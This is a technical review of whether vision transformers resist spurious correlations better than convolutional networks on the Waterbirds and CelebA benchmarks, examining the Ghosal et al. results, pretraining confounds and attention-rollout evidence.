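# Vision transformers versus convolutional networks on spurious-correlation benchmarks

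## The benchmarks and the networks being compared

Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks that learn to label pictures from labeled examples, and they can pick up anything the examples of a class have in common. If most training photographs of seabirds show water behind the bird, a network can label most of them correctly from the water alone, but it will then fail on a gull in a forest. Researchers measure this failure with spurious-correlation benchmarks, which are datasets where most training images contain such a correlation and the test scores the exceptions separately.

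For most of the 2010s, the networks under test were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters over the image. The vision transformer, introduced in 2020, cuts the image into patches and mixes information between all of them at once through an operation called self-attention. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, reported that transformers with enough pretraining resist misleading cues better than CNNs do. If transformers score higher on these tests, it is hard to tell whether the cause is attention or the pretraining data, because people usually download these networks with weights already trained on a large dataset, which often differs between networks.

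### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the label in most training images but does not define the class, such as a water background for waterbirds. A core feature, such as the bird's shape, defines the class. Images that share a label and a value of the spurious feature form a group, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. In a minority group, the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

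Ordinary training goes by the name empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the network settings θ that make the average loss over all n training images as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is an image, y its label, and ℓ a penalty for a wrong or unconfident answer. The formula does not include groups. A group with 1% of the images contributes 1% of the terms, so a network can perform poorly on it with little increase in the loss.

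Worst-group accuracy makes that neglect visible. For a classifier f and a set of groups G, with n_g test images in group g, it is the minimum over the groups:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A network that relies on core features should have similar accuracy in every group, while one that relies on the spurious feature should be much less accurate in the minority groups. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which a network ignores the core features entirely and has zero accuracy in the minority groups.

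### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of the comparison uses two datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The birds come from CUB, a set of bird photographs with a species label and a pixel-level outline for every bird. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes) as waterbirds, and all other birds as landbirds. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a background from Places, a collection of scene photographs, using ocean or lake scenes for water and bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set, 95% of each class has the matching background. In the validation set (for choosing settings) and the test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds so that the groups that are rare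 in training have enough images to measure performance.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits with annotated attributes. The usual task is to classify hair as blond or non-blond, and gender is the spurious feature. The imbalance comes from the original photographs, not from pasting images together, and it persists in the test set. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on training methods for shifts between groups, gives the counts for both datasets.

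| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds: waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA: non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA: non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA: blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
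| CelebA: blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

These splits are still standard, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists the same training counts for both datasets. Some versions of Waterbirds differ, however. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports trivially different training counts, with 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water, but its validation set is as skewed as its training set and has only 13 waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the standard split. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on those 13 images is largely a matter of chance.

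A classifier that uses only the background, labeling birds on water as waterbirds and birds on land as landbirds, is right for the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set. That is 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95%. It misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Average accuracy can therefore be high for a classifier that has learned nothing about birds, and worst-group accuracy, here 0%, is needed to detect the failure.

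Real networks do better than that. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard CNN, with ERM until it stopped improving, it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The network had fitted the exceptions in training without learning anything from them that applied to new ones. For CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Comparing architectures on these benchmarks therefore mostly measures how well each one generalizes from a handful of counterexamples.

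In Waterbirds, each background predicts a different label: 98% of the training images with a land background show landbirds, and 85% of those with a water background show waterbirds. CelebA is less symmetrical, because "non-blond" is the better guess for both genders. Although 94% of the blond people in its training images are women, only 24% of the women are blond. Always answering "non-blond" is correct for 85% of the training images. A network can still use gender to rule out blond hair, since 98% of the men are not blond. Blond men are the group most affected, and a network can misclassify them both because of their gender and because blond hair is the rarer label.

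Some studies also use the same benchmark name for a different task. Ghosal and colleagues classified hair as gray or non-gray, and 3,208 of their 4,010 gray-haired training images show men, a correlation of about 80%. That version seems much easier. Ghosal and Li (2023), the journal version of the same paper, reports 83.1% worst-group accuracy for a small ResNet-type CNN with modest pretraining, while Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% on blond hair. The task may not explain the whole gap, because the networks and training settings also differ. Even so, gray-hair and blond-hair scores are not directly comparable, because they measure different tasks.

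At 85% accuracy, the standard error from the finite test group alone is about 1.4 percentage points for the 642 waterbirds on land and about 2.7 points for the 180 blond men. Taking the minimum over groups adds some noise. A lead of one or two points on either benchmark, from a single training run, is therefore very weak evidence that one network is better.

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) sets three conditions for a useful benchmark. ERM should produce unequal accuracies across groups, different training methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with a similar degree of difficulty from the spurious feature should rank methods similarly. Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three, while a well-known ImageNet background test meets none. Even so, methods' scores on Waterbirds correlate only mildly with their scores on CelebA.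 The paper ranks training methods rather than architectures, so meeting its conditions does not necessarily make a benchmark valid for comparing architectures, but the weak correlation is a reason not to expect one ranking of networks to hold on both.

### Why averages may not compare across papers

Papers usually report average test accuracy alongside worst-group accuracy, but not all compute the average the same way. The Waterbirds test set has a different mix of groups from the training set, so Sagawa and colleagues and Izmailov and colleagues compute accuracy within each of the four test groups, then average the results weighted by each group's share of the training set. This estimates the network's accuracy on new images with the same correlation as the training set. Another option is to compute the share of all test images classified correctly. The background-only classifier scores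 95% by the weighted average and exactly 50% (2,897 of 5,794) by the unweighted count.

Published results seem to use both conventions. Ghosal and Li report an average accuracy of 86.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 63.5% for a small CNN called BiT-S-R50x1. Sagawa and colleagues report 97.3% and 60.0% for a ResNet-50, so the averages differ by eleven points even though the worst-group accuracies are close. If 86.3% were a training-weighted average, the network would have to misclassify at least one in eight of the easy images, those with the matching background, after fitting the training set perfectly. That is hard to believe, so the figure is probably a plain average over the test set. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weighting, which is another reason to prefer it when comparing results across papers.

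### How a convolution layer and a self-attention layer work

A CNN receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolution layer with 3×3 filters goes to each position, takes the nine pixels around it, multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results:

$$z_{i,j} = \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1} W_{a,b}\, x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

The output z is a new grid, usually with many more numbers (channels) per position, one for each filter. The network applies a simple nonlinear function to z and passes the result to another convolution layer. Because the weights W are the same at every position, a beak produces the same response in the top left corner as in the bottom right. Each layer combines values from only a 3×3 area, so distant parts of the image cannot influence each other at first. A position depends on a 5×5 area after two layers and a 7×7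 area after three. Most networks also shrink the grid at intervals, which makes this area grow faster. Near the end, the network averages over all positions, and a final linear layer turns the average into a label.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translating text, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, so a 224×224 image with 16×16 patches gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch came from. The network also puts an extra vector called the class token at the front of the sequence to collect information about the whole image.

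A self-attention layer then computes three new vectors from each patch vector: a query, a key and a value. To update one patch, the layer takes the dot product of that patch's query with the keys of all patches, its own included. A large product means a good match. The layer divides the products by a constant to keep them in a workable range, and a softmax function turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The patch's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and keys of length d_k, the whole operation fits on one line:

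$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and joins their outputs. A small network then processes each vector separately. The base-size model has twelve of these layers. After the last one, a classifier predicts the image's class from the class token's vector.

Self-attention differs from convolution in two ways that matter for spurious features. First, a single self-attention layer connects every patch with every other, while a stack of convolutions needs many layers to connect opposite edges of an image. Second, a trained convolution applies the same weights to every image, while a self-attention layer computes its mixing weights from the content of each image. For example, a patch on a bird's wing can draw mostly on other bird patches and give the sea almost no weight.

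It can equally well do the reverse, since nothing in the formula favors birds over water. Before the experiments, there were arguments for either outcome. Ghosal and colleagues remark that all-to-all connections might be expected to make a network more prone to pick up spurious correlations. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, say the usual conjecture in the literature is the opposite, that global communication within the image leads to more robust features. The two designs differ in inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that is built into an architecture. CNNs have a strong bias toward local patterns that look the same everywhere, while a vision transformer has very little of this bias and must learn spatial relations from data.

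### Pretraining, and the families of networks

Researchers almost never train these networks on Waterbirds from scratch, because its 4,795 images are too few to learn from. Ghosal and Li found that without pretraining, both transformers and CNNs memorize the training set and fail on the test set. Researchers usually pretrain the network to classify a large general dataset, then fine-tune it on the benchmark. In fine-tuning, they replace the final layer with a new one that has an output for each of the benchmark's classes, and continue training on the benchmark's images.

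The two common pretraining datasets are ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k, which contains ImageNet-1k and has about 21,000 classes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put the size of ImageNet-21k at 14 million images, while Ghosal and Li put it at 12.8 million. Some papers call it ImageNet-22k. A network's results on these benchmarks depend a good deal on which of the two datasets it was pretrained on.

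ResNet is the classic CNN. Its blocks add their output to their input instead of replacing it, which makes very deep stacks trainable. ResNet-50, with 50 layers and about 25 million parameters (learned weights), is the default in this literature. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) presents a recipe for pretraining large ResNets and then fine-tuning them. BiT networks differ from the original ResNet mainly in how they normalize signals between layers. BiT-S was pretrained on ImageNet-1k and BiT-M on ImageNet-21k. In a name like BiT-M-R50x3, R50 gives the depth and x3 means three times the usual number of channels.

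ConvNeXt is a CNN redesigned to resemble a transformer, but without attention. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from ResNet-50 and changed one thing at a time, tracking accuracy on ImageNet-1k. They first replaced the old training recipe with the one used for transformers, which raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. They then cut the input image into 4×4 patches, widened the filters from 3×3 to 7×7, applied each filter to a single channel, and removed most of the nonlinear functions and normalization steps. These and a few other design changes together added about as much as the new recipe had, bringing accuracy to 81.4%, slightly higher than that of a transformer needing similar compute.

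ViT is the vision transformer as Dosovitskiy and colleagues designed it. The comparisons here mostly use the Tiny (5.6 million parameters), Small (22 million) and Base (86 million) sizes. The number after the slash in names like ViT-B/16 is the patch size in pixels.

DeiT was designed to reduce ViT's need for large training datasets. According to *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B but is trained only on ImageNet-1k, with a recipe better suited to limited data. (One variant adds an extra token through which the transformer also learns from the outputs of another network.) DeiT therefore helps separate the effects of architecture from those of pretraining, although its training also uses heavier data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). DeiT-III is a later version, available pretrained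 on either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k.

Swin, introduced in *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), restricts self-attention to windows of 7×7 patches, with each patch initially covering 4×4 pixels. The windows shift by about half their width in the next layer, so patches that were separated by a border can exchange information. Between stages, the network merges each 2×2 block of patches into one. Because attention is limited to fixed-size windows, its computation grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of its square. The design also restores some of the local bias of a CNN. Since Swin uses self-attention without global reach in any single layer, it is useful for testing claims that global reach is what helps.

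### What changes along with the architecture

A published score for "a transformer" or "a CNN" depends on how the network was trained as well as on its architecture, and pretraining data is the part that most often differs. Pinto and colleagues point to a robustness study that compared transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k with CNNs trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k. Pretraining can have a large effect even when the architecture is the same. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that simply fine-tuning DINOv2, a ViT pretrained without labels, beats all earlier robustness methods in its comparison on background benchmarks, and that the same ViT-B with ImageNet pretraining does not.

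The training recipe covers the optimizer (the rule for updating weights), the learning rate (the size of each update), augmentation, regularization and length of training. Its effect can be larger than any difference between architectures. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM scored 60.0% in its worst Waterbirds group after 300 passes through the data, 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) partly matched the recipes by training a small DeiT for 100 passes, as is customary for ResNets, instead of the usual 300. Pinto and colleagues object that this handicaps the transformer, and they train each network with its own best recipe. I doubt there is a neutral choice, because a shared recipe suits one architecture better and separate recipes add a second difference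 between the networks.

Parameter count is the difference that papers most often try to control. Bai and colleagues criticize earlier work for comparing ResNet-50, which has 25 million parameters, with ViT-B, which has 86 million. But networks with similar parameter counts can still differ greatly in computation. Pinto and colleagues note that ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have a little over 300 million parameters, yet ViT-L/16 needs about four times the computation per image because it uses smaller patches and so processes four times as many.

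Image resolution has a similar effect. Ghosal and Li fine-tuned their ViTs for Waterbirds at 384×384 pixels, which gives 576 patches per image instead of the 196 at 224×224, so the same bird covers about three times as many patches.

Tuning effort is the hardest of these to see from a results table. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tests a training method on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and then with a ViT. For the ViT, the experimenters switched the optimizer, cut the learning rate a hundredfold and raised the weight penalty tenfold, following a general rule instead of searching for good settings again. With the ViT, the method reached slightly higher average accuracy and slightly lower worst-group accuracy. This was enough to check that the method still works on another architecture, which was the purpose of the test, but the lower worst-group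 accuracy may reflect the lack of tuning rather than a weakness of transformers.

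## The 2022 result that vision transformers beat convolutional networks

Ghosal and colleagues set out to remove the most obvious difference that tends to accompany architecture, the pretraining dataset. They used ERM to fine-tune three vision transformers and three BiT networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and reported the mean of three runs for each. They argued that the comparison isolates the effect of architecture because all six networks had the same pretraining dataset.

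| Network | Parameters (millions) | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA gray hair, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| ViT-S/16 | 21.8 | 96.3 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 5.6 | 89.5 | 71.7 | 88.6 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 211 | 94.9 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 42.5 | 94.1 | 77.5 | 89.3 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 23.5 | 92.1 | 75.1 | 87.7 |

On Waterbirds, ViT-B beat the best CNN, BiT-M-R50x3, by 8.8 points in worst-group accuracy with well under half the parameters. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, as it usually is, ViT-B misclassified about 69 of the group's 642 test images and BiT-M-R50x3 about 125. Noise probably doesn't explain the gap, since ViT-B's three runs had a standard deviation of about two points and the limited size of the test group adds an error of one or two more. ViT-S and BiT-M-R50x1, the pair closest in size,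 are about ten points apart.

The smallest transformer, ViT-Ti, was an exception, scoring below all three CNNs on Waterbirds. It was also the only network that failed to fit the training set, with 81.6% accuracy in its worst training group, compared with 100% for the other five. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to its small capacity, which seems reasonable, since it has a quarter of the parameters of the next smallest network. But the spread among the transformers (17.6 points from ViT-Ti to ViT-B) is twice the gap between the best transformer and the best CNN.

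On CelebA, where the task was to predict gray hair and the spurious feature was gender, ViT-B led BiT-M-R50x3 by 4.3 points. That lead is fairly clear, but ViT-S's lead of 1.7 points is about the size of its own standard deviation across runs, and ViT-Ti varied by almost four points from run to run. A second table in the same preprint lists ViT-Ti at 84.6% instead of 88.6%.

### Fewer counterexamples

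The five networks that fitted the Waterbirds training set differ in how well they generalize from the minority groups. To examine this, Ghosal and colleagues removed a growing share of the 56 waterbirds on land from the training set and fine-tuned ViT-S and BiT-M-R50x1 on what was left. Both networks got worse, but the CNN, BiT-M-R50x1, did so faster. With 90% of those images gone, leaving five or six, its worst-group accuracy was close to random guessing.

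They concluded from this that transformers are more robust because they generalize better from the examples where the correlation fails. The experiment does show that the transformer's lead survives when these counterexamples become scarcer, but the explanation nearly restates the result. If two networks both fit the counterexamples in training and one does better on new ones, it has generalized better from them, whatever the cause. Attention, better pretrained features and a more suitable fine-tuning recipe could each produce the same curves.

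### The same bird on two backgrounds

Worst-group accuracy compares different birds on different backgrounds. Ghosal and colleagues also wanted to know what happens when only the background changes. They cut out each bird, pasted it onto a water scene and a land scene, and counted how often a correct prediction survived the change. Write x for one image of the pair, x̄ for the same bird on the other background, and f for the classifier. The consistency measure is then

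$$\text{Consistency}(f) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(\bar{x}_i) = f(x_i)]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]}$$

with N = 11,788 pairs. This is the formula as Ghosal and Li corrected it in the journal version. The preprint divided by N, which does not match the description in words. ViT-B's score is the same in both versions, so the error was probably in the formula and not in the computation.

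ViT-B kept 93.9% of its correct predictions and ViT-S kept 93.3%. Among the CNNs, BiT-M-R50x3 kept 92.9%, R101x1 kept 92.2% and R50x1 kept 88.9%. ViT-B therefore leads the best CNN by 1 point on this measure, compared with 8.8 points in worst-group accuracy.

Averaging should produce much of this shrinkage. The number of pairs equals the number of birds in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets combined (4,795 + 1,199 + 5,794), so the test very likely includes every bird in the dataset. Only 23% of them are waterbirds. Suppose BiT-M-R50x3 differed from ViT-B only in misclassifying an extra 8.8% of the waterbirds when they appear on land. Its consistency over all birds would then be about two points lower. In addition, 41% of the birds would come from the training set, which both networks had already learned to classify correctly. If a new background rarely changes the prediction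 for those birds, the expected gap falls to about 1.2 points, close to the gap Ghosal and colleagues measured.

The two results are therefore compatible, but the small gap limits what we can conclude from the large one. For the great majority of birds, changing the background affects ViT-B and BiT-M-R50x3 about equally often. The transformer's advantage seems confined to a small group of images, so "more robust" is a rather broad description of it.

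The consistency measure also leaves out every bird that the network gets wrong in the first image of the pair. If a network mistakes a gull for a landbird on both backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy falls but its consistency is unaffected. Some of the CNNs' deficit in worst-group accuracy could therefore come from weaker recognition of birds rather than heavier reliance on the background. The published averages cannot separate these two kinds of error. That would require counting, for each network, the waterbirds it gets wrong only on land and those it gets wrong on both backgrounds.

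ViT-Ti shows why worst-group accuracy and consistency should be read together. Its worst-group accuracy is only 3.4 points below that of BiT-M-R50x1, but its consistency is 77.6%, more than eleven points lower. This is probably because it also misclassifies many landbirds on water. These make up a much larger share of the pairs, but they do not affect worst-group accuracy as long as another group does worse.

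### Backgrounds without birds

A third test uses scenes without birds. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, had run a Waterbirds classifier on pictures of empty lakes and forests. The classifier has only two labels, so it must call each scene a waterbird or a landbird. Their ResNet-18, a small CNN, labeled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. A good classifier can still be less confident about these scenes than about pictures of real birds, and the test measures this difference in confidence.

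Confidence here means the energy score, which comes from the network's raw outputs f_k(x), one for each class k:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Large outputs give a low energy. If a network has learned to respond to birds, empty scenes should have higher energy than bird pictures. The usual summary is the AUROC, the probability, expressed as a percentage, that a randomly chosen bird picture gets a lower energy than a randomly chosen empty scene. A perfect detector scores 100 and guessing scores 50. A second summary, FPR95, is the share of empty scenes that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of bird pictures pass, so lower is better.

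| Network | AUROC | FPR95 | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 56.8 | 89.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 87.0 | 62.2 | 85.5 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 71.6 | 79.5 | 71.7 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 59.0 | 96.0 | 80.5 |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 59.5 | 95.5 | 77.5 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 63.4 | 95.1 | 75.1 |

This is the largest difference that Ghosal and colleagues found between the two families with ImageNet-21k pretraining. Guessing would give an FPR95 of 95, so at that threshold the BiT networks were no better than chance at telling empty scenes from birds. Even ViT-B mistook more than half of the empty scenes for birds.

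A plain CNN has done much better than BiT on nearly the same test, so the gap between 91.0 and 59.0 is probably not just a difference between attention and convolution. Ming and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached an AUROC of 79.8, with a standard deviation of 8.4 over four runs, when fine-tuned on a version of Waterbirds in which 90% of each class had the matching background. The standard Waterbirds has a somewhat stronger correlation, 95%, which should make the test harder. But raising the correlation from 70% to 90% had lowered the ResNet-18's AUROC by only about one point, so another five percentage points can hardly explain a drop to 59. Something about BiT, or about how Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned it, probably makes its energy scores uninformative here.

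The order within the BiT family supports the same conclusion. The three CNNs rank in opposite orders on worst-group accuracy and AUROC, with R50x3 highest on the first and lowest on the second. This should not happen if both numbers measured reliance on the background. Energy depends on the size of the network's outputs as well as on which features it uses, and the training recipe can change that size.

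The gap does not carry over to CelebA either. The equivalent of the empty scenes there is photographs of bald men, which show the spurious feature but no hair color. ViT-B scored 88.4, the three CNNs scored between 85.3 and 85.7, and ViT-Ti scored far lower, at 72.7.

### The reversal with ImageNet-1k pretraining

Ghosal and colleagues then repeated the Waterbirds comparison with networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which has about a tenth as much data as the earlier pretraining set. They replaced ViT with DeiT and BiT-M with BiT-S, and this time the convolutional networks outperformed the transformers.

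| Architecture | Worst group, ImageNet-21k | Worst group, ImageNet-1k | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B / DeiT-B | 89.3 | 44.6 | 44.7 |
| ViT-S / DeiT-S | 85.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| ViT-Ti / DeiT-Ti | 71.7 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| BiT R50x3 | 80.5 | 60.3 | 20.2 |
| BiT R101x1 | 77.5 | 64.9 | 12.6 |
| BiT R50x1 | 75.1 | 63.5 | 11.6 |

Every CNN now beat every transformer by at least 13 points, a bigger lead than the transformers had with ImageNet-21k. Consistency also reversed, with the DeiT networks at 71% to 74% and the BiT-S networks at 78% to 81%. Larger networks no longer did better. DeiT-B scored slightly below DeiT-S, and R50x3 was the weakest of the three CNNs.

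The preprint's explanation is based on inductive bias. Ghosal and colleagues suggested that, with limited pretraining data, a transformer's all-to-all connections pick up spurious correlations in the fine-tuning data, while a CNN's built-in preferences partly protect it. That fits the numbers, but the transformer rows in the table differ in both pretraining dataset and augmentation, which is heavier for DeiT. It is therefore unclear how much of the 44.7-point difference comes from the dataset. The BiT rows give a cleaner comparison because BiT-S and BiT-M come from the same family and use much the same recipe. Their results differ by 12 to 20 points.

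On CelebA the reversal was always small, and it may not be real. In the preprint, the DeiT networks scored 85.7% to 88.0% and the BiT-S networks 88.3% to 90.9%. In the journal version, Ghosal and Li list much lower scores for two of the three BiT-S networks, with R101x1 at 84.9% instead of 90.2% and R50x1 at 83.1% instead of 90.9%. The average accuracies are unchanged, and the discussion does not mention the revision. With the new figures, those two CNNs fall below all three DeiT networks. In the old figures, pretraining R50x1 on the larger dataset oddly lowered its score from 90.9% to 87.7%. With the new figure, pretraining on the larger dataset raises the score by 4.6 points, in line with the study's other results.

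The original 2022 claim was conditional, so citing the paper as evidence that transformers are more robust in general leaves out the condition.

### From the preprint to the journal version

In the preprint's abstract, Ghosal and colleagues wrote that ViTs are more robust to spurious correlations than CNNs when the pretraining dataset is large enough. Their abstract for a workshop at ICML 2022, a machine learning conference, has the same sentence. The journal version, by Ghosal and Li alone, appeared online in October 2023 and in the 2024 volume. It has the same title and main Waterbirds scores but makes a different claim.

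In the journal version, Ghosal and Li removed the sentence comparing ViTs with CNNs from the abstract. They write instead that "for transformers, larger models and more pre-training data significantly improve robustness". They also changed their research question from "Are Vision Transformers more robust to spurious correlations compared to CNNs?" in the preprint to only whether ViTs are robust.

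The first finding in the preprint's conclusion was that ViTs are more robust than CNNs with large-scale pretraining and much less robust without it. In the journal version, the first finding is that more pretraining data and larger networks help, and that both kinds of network have limited robustness with little pretraining data. The finding about little pretraining data depends partly on which networks are in the table. Ghosal and Li replaced DeiT with DeiT-III in a larger table that also includes Swin and ConvNeXt, so the transformer scores in the forties no longer appear. They also left out the preprint's test of restricting how far each patch could attend, and its conclusion that global attention is crucial.

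The rewriting is incomplete. The CelebA section still calls ViTs "more robust", and the discussion of the experiment with fewer counterexamples still ends by explaining "the additional robustness of ViT models". The abstract and the results could therefore leave readers with different ideas of what Ghosal and Li believe about CNNs. The data better support the abstract, because network size and pretraining data improve the Waterbirds scores in both families, while the ranking of the families depends on the pretraining dataset.

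### What the same dataset leaves uncontrolled

All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so the transformers did not win because they had seen more images or more classes. Many earlier comparisons could not rule out that explanation. Doing so is the main strength of the 2022 design, although sharing a dataset does not make the pretraining equal.

Ghosal and colleagues downloaded pretrained networks, taking the ViTs from timm, a public library of image networks, and the BiT networks from their developers' repository. The ViTs are probably those from *How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021), which timm distributes. Steiner and colleagues pretrained ViTs under 28 combinations of augmentation, regularization and weight penalty, and on ImageNet-21k they used either 30 or 300 passes through the data. With 30 passes, any augmentation or regularization lowered accuracy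 for all but the largest networks. With 300 passes it helped more of them, though it still hurt the small ones.

Steiner and colleagues found that the right augmentation and regularization helped ViTs roughly as much as ten times more data. With these additions, the best ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-1k about matched the same networks pretrained without them on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger. Two networks pretrained on the same dataset can therefore differ as much as if they had been pretrained on different ones. They measured ordinary accuracy, so the factor of ten may not hold for worst-group accuracy, and the 2022 comparison did not test whether it does. But a ViT picked from a large search over recipes still has an advantage, unrelated to attention, over a CNN pretrained with the one simple recipe of Kolesnikov and colleagues.

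The ViTs and the BiT networks were also fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of training steps. And BiT is a single family of CNNs, built on a ResNet design that predates the vision transformer by several years. Within months of the preprint, Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.9% on Waterbirds, 0.4 points below ViT-B, with a large ConvNeXt also pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The 8.8-point gap is safest to read as a difference between particular ViT and BiT checkpoints, each with its own training recipe.

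## Whether attention explains the advantage

Ghosal and colleagues concluded that global attention plays a crucial role in ViT's resistance to spurious correlations. They hypothesize that the network can find the bird and discount the background because any patch can draw on information from any other. If attention explains the lead over BiT, ViT's attention should fall on the bird even when the background is correlated with the wrong label, and a transformer with little long-range attention should lose much of its advantage.

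### Where the attention falls

To see where ViT-B's attention goes, Ghosal and colleagues used attention rollout, a method that Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020 for language transformers. In one layer, the attention weights form a matrix A, where the entry in row i and column j is the weight that patch i gives to patch j. The last layer's matrix is hard to interpret by itself, because by then each patch's vector already mixes information from many others. Rollout traces the mixing back to the input by multiplying the matrices of all L layers. In its usual form, it averages A over the heads and computes

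$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \tilde{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right)$$

Each layer adds its output to its input, so part of every vector passes through unchanged, and the identity matrix I represents that part. Each entry of R estimates how much information from one input patch reaches another patch's final vector.

Ghosal and colleagues applied this to ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning on Waterbirds. Without the class token, R is a 576×576 matrix. For each of the 576 patches, they found the one, five or ten patches with the highest weights and marked them in red on the photograph. Patches from all over the image had their highest weights on the same patches, so the marks clustered in a few places on the beak, claws and plumage. This was also true of a waterbird on land, where the background suggests the wrong label.

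Rollout tends to make patches agree whatever the network has learned, so the agreement here is less remarkable than it looks. Multiplying by another layer's matrix replaces each row of the product with a weighted average of all its rows, which makes the rows more alike. After twelve layers, even patches in opposite corners will tend to rank the others similarly. It is informative that the patches they all rank highly lie on the bird, but Ghosal and colleagues showed this in example images and gave no count over the test set. Rollout also ignores the value vectors that the weights multiply, so a patch with a high weight may still contribute little to the label. The matrix also leaves out the class token, which the classifier reads.

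In the journal version, Ghosal and Li repeated the analysis with ViT-Ti, the smallest transformer. Its attention fell on the bird in majority-group images but on the background in minority-group images. They take this as a direct link between robustness and the patches that receive attention. The link may well be real, but it is poor evidence that attention causes the robustness, because ViT-Ti has the same global attention mechanism as the larger transformers. ViT-Ti also classifies at least 71.7% of every group correctly, so either the published examples aren't typical of the minority groups, or the network can attend mostly to the background and still identify the bird correctly.

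Pinto and colleagues tested which of two cues networks with and without attention rely on. They joined a handwritten digit and a small color photograph into one picture, so that each half predicted the label perfectly in training, with a 0 always paired with a car and a 1 with a truck. They fine-tuned thirteen networks on these pictures (six BiTs, three ConvNeXts, two ViTs and two Swins), then randomized one half at test time. With random photographs, twelve of the thirteen still scored above 99%. With random digits, the same twelve scored between 48% and 49%, no better than guessing. The exception, ViT-L/16, scored 95.7% with random photographs and 52.8% with random digits, so it too used little besides the digit. In ViT-B/16, attention had no particular focus in the first layer and concentrated around the digit in later ones.

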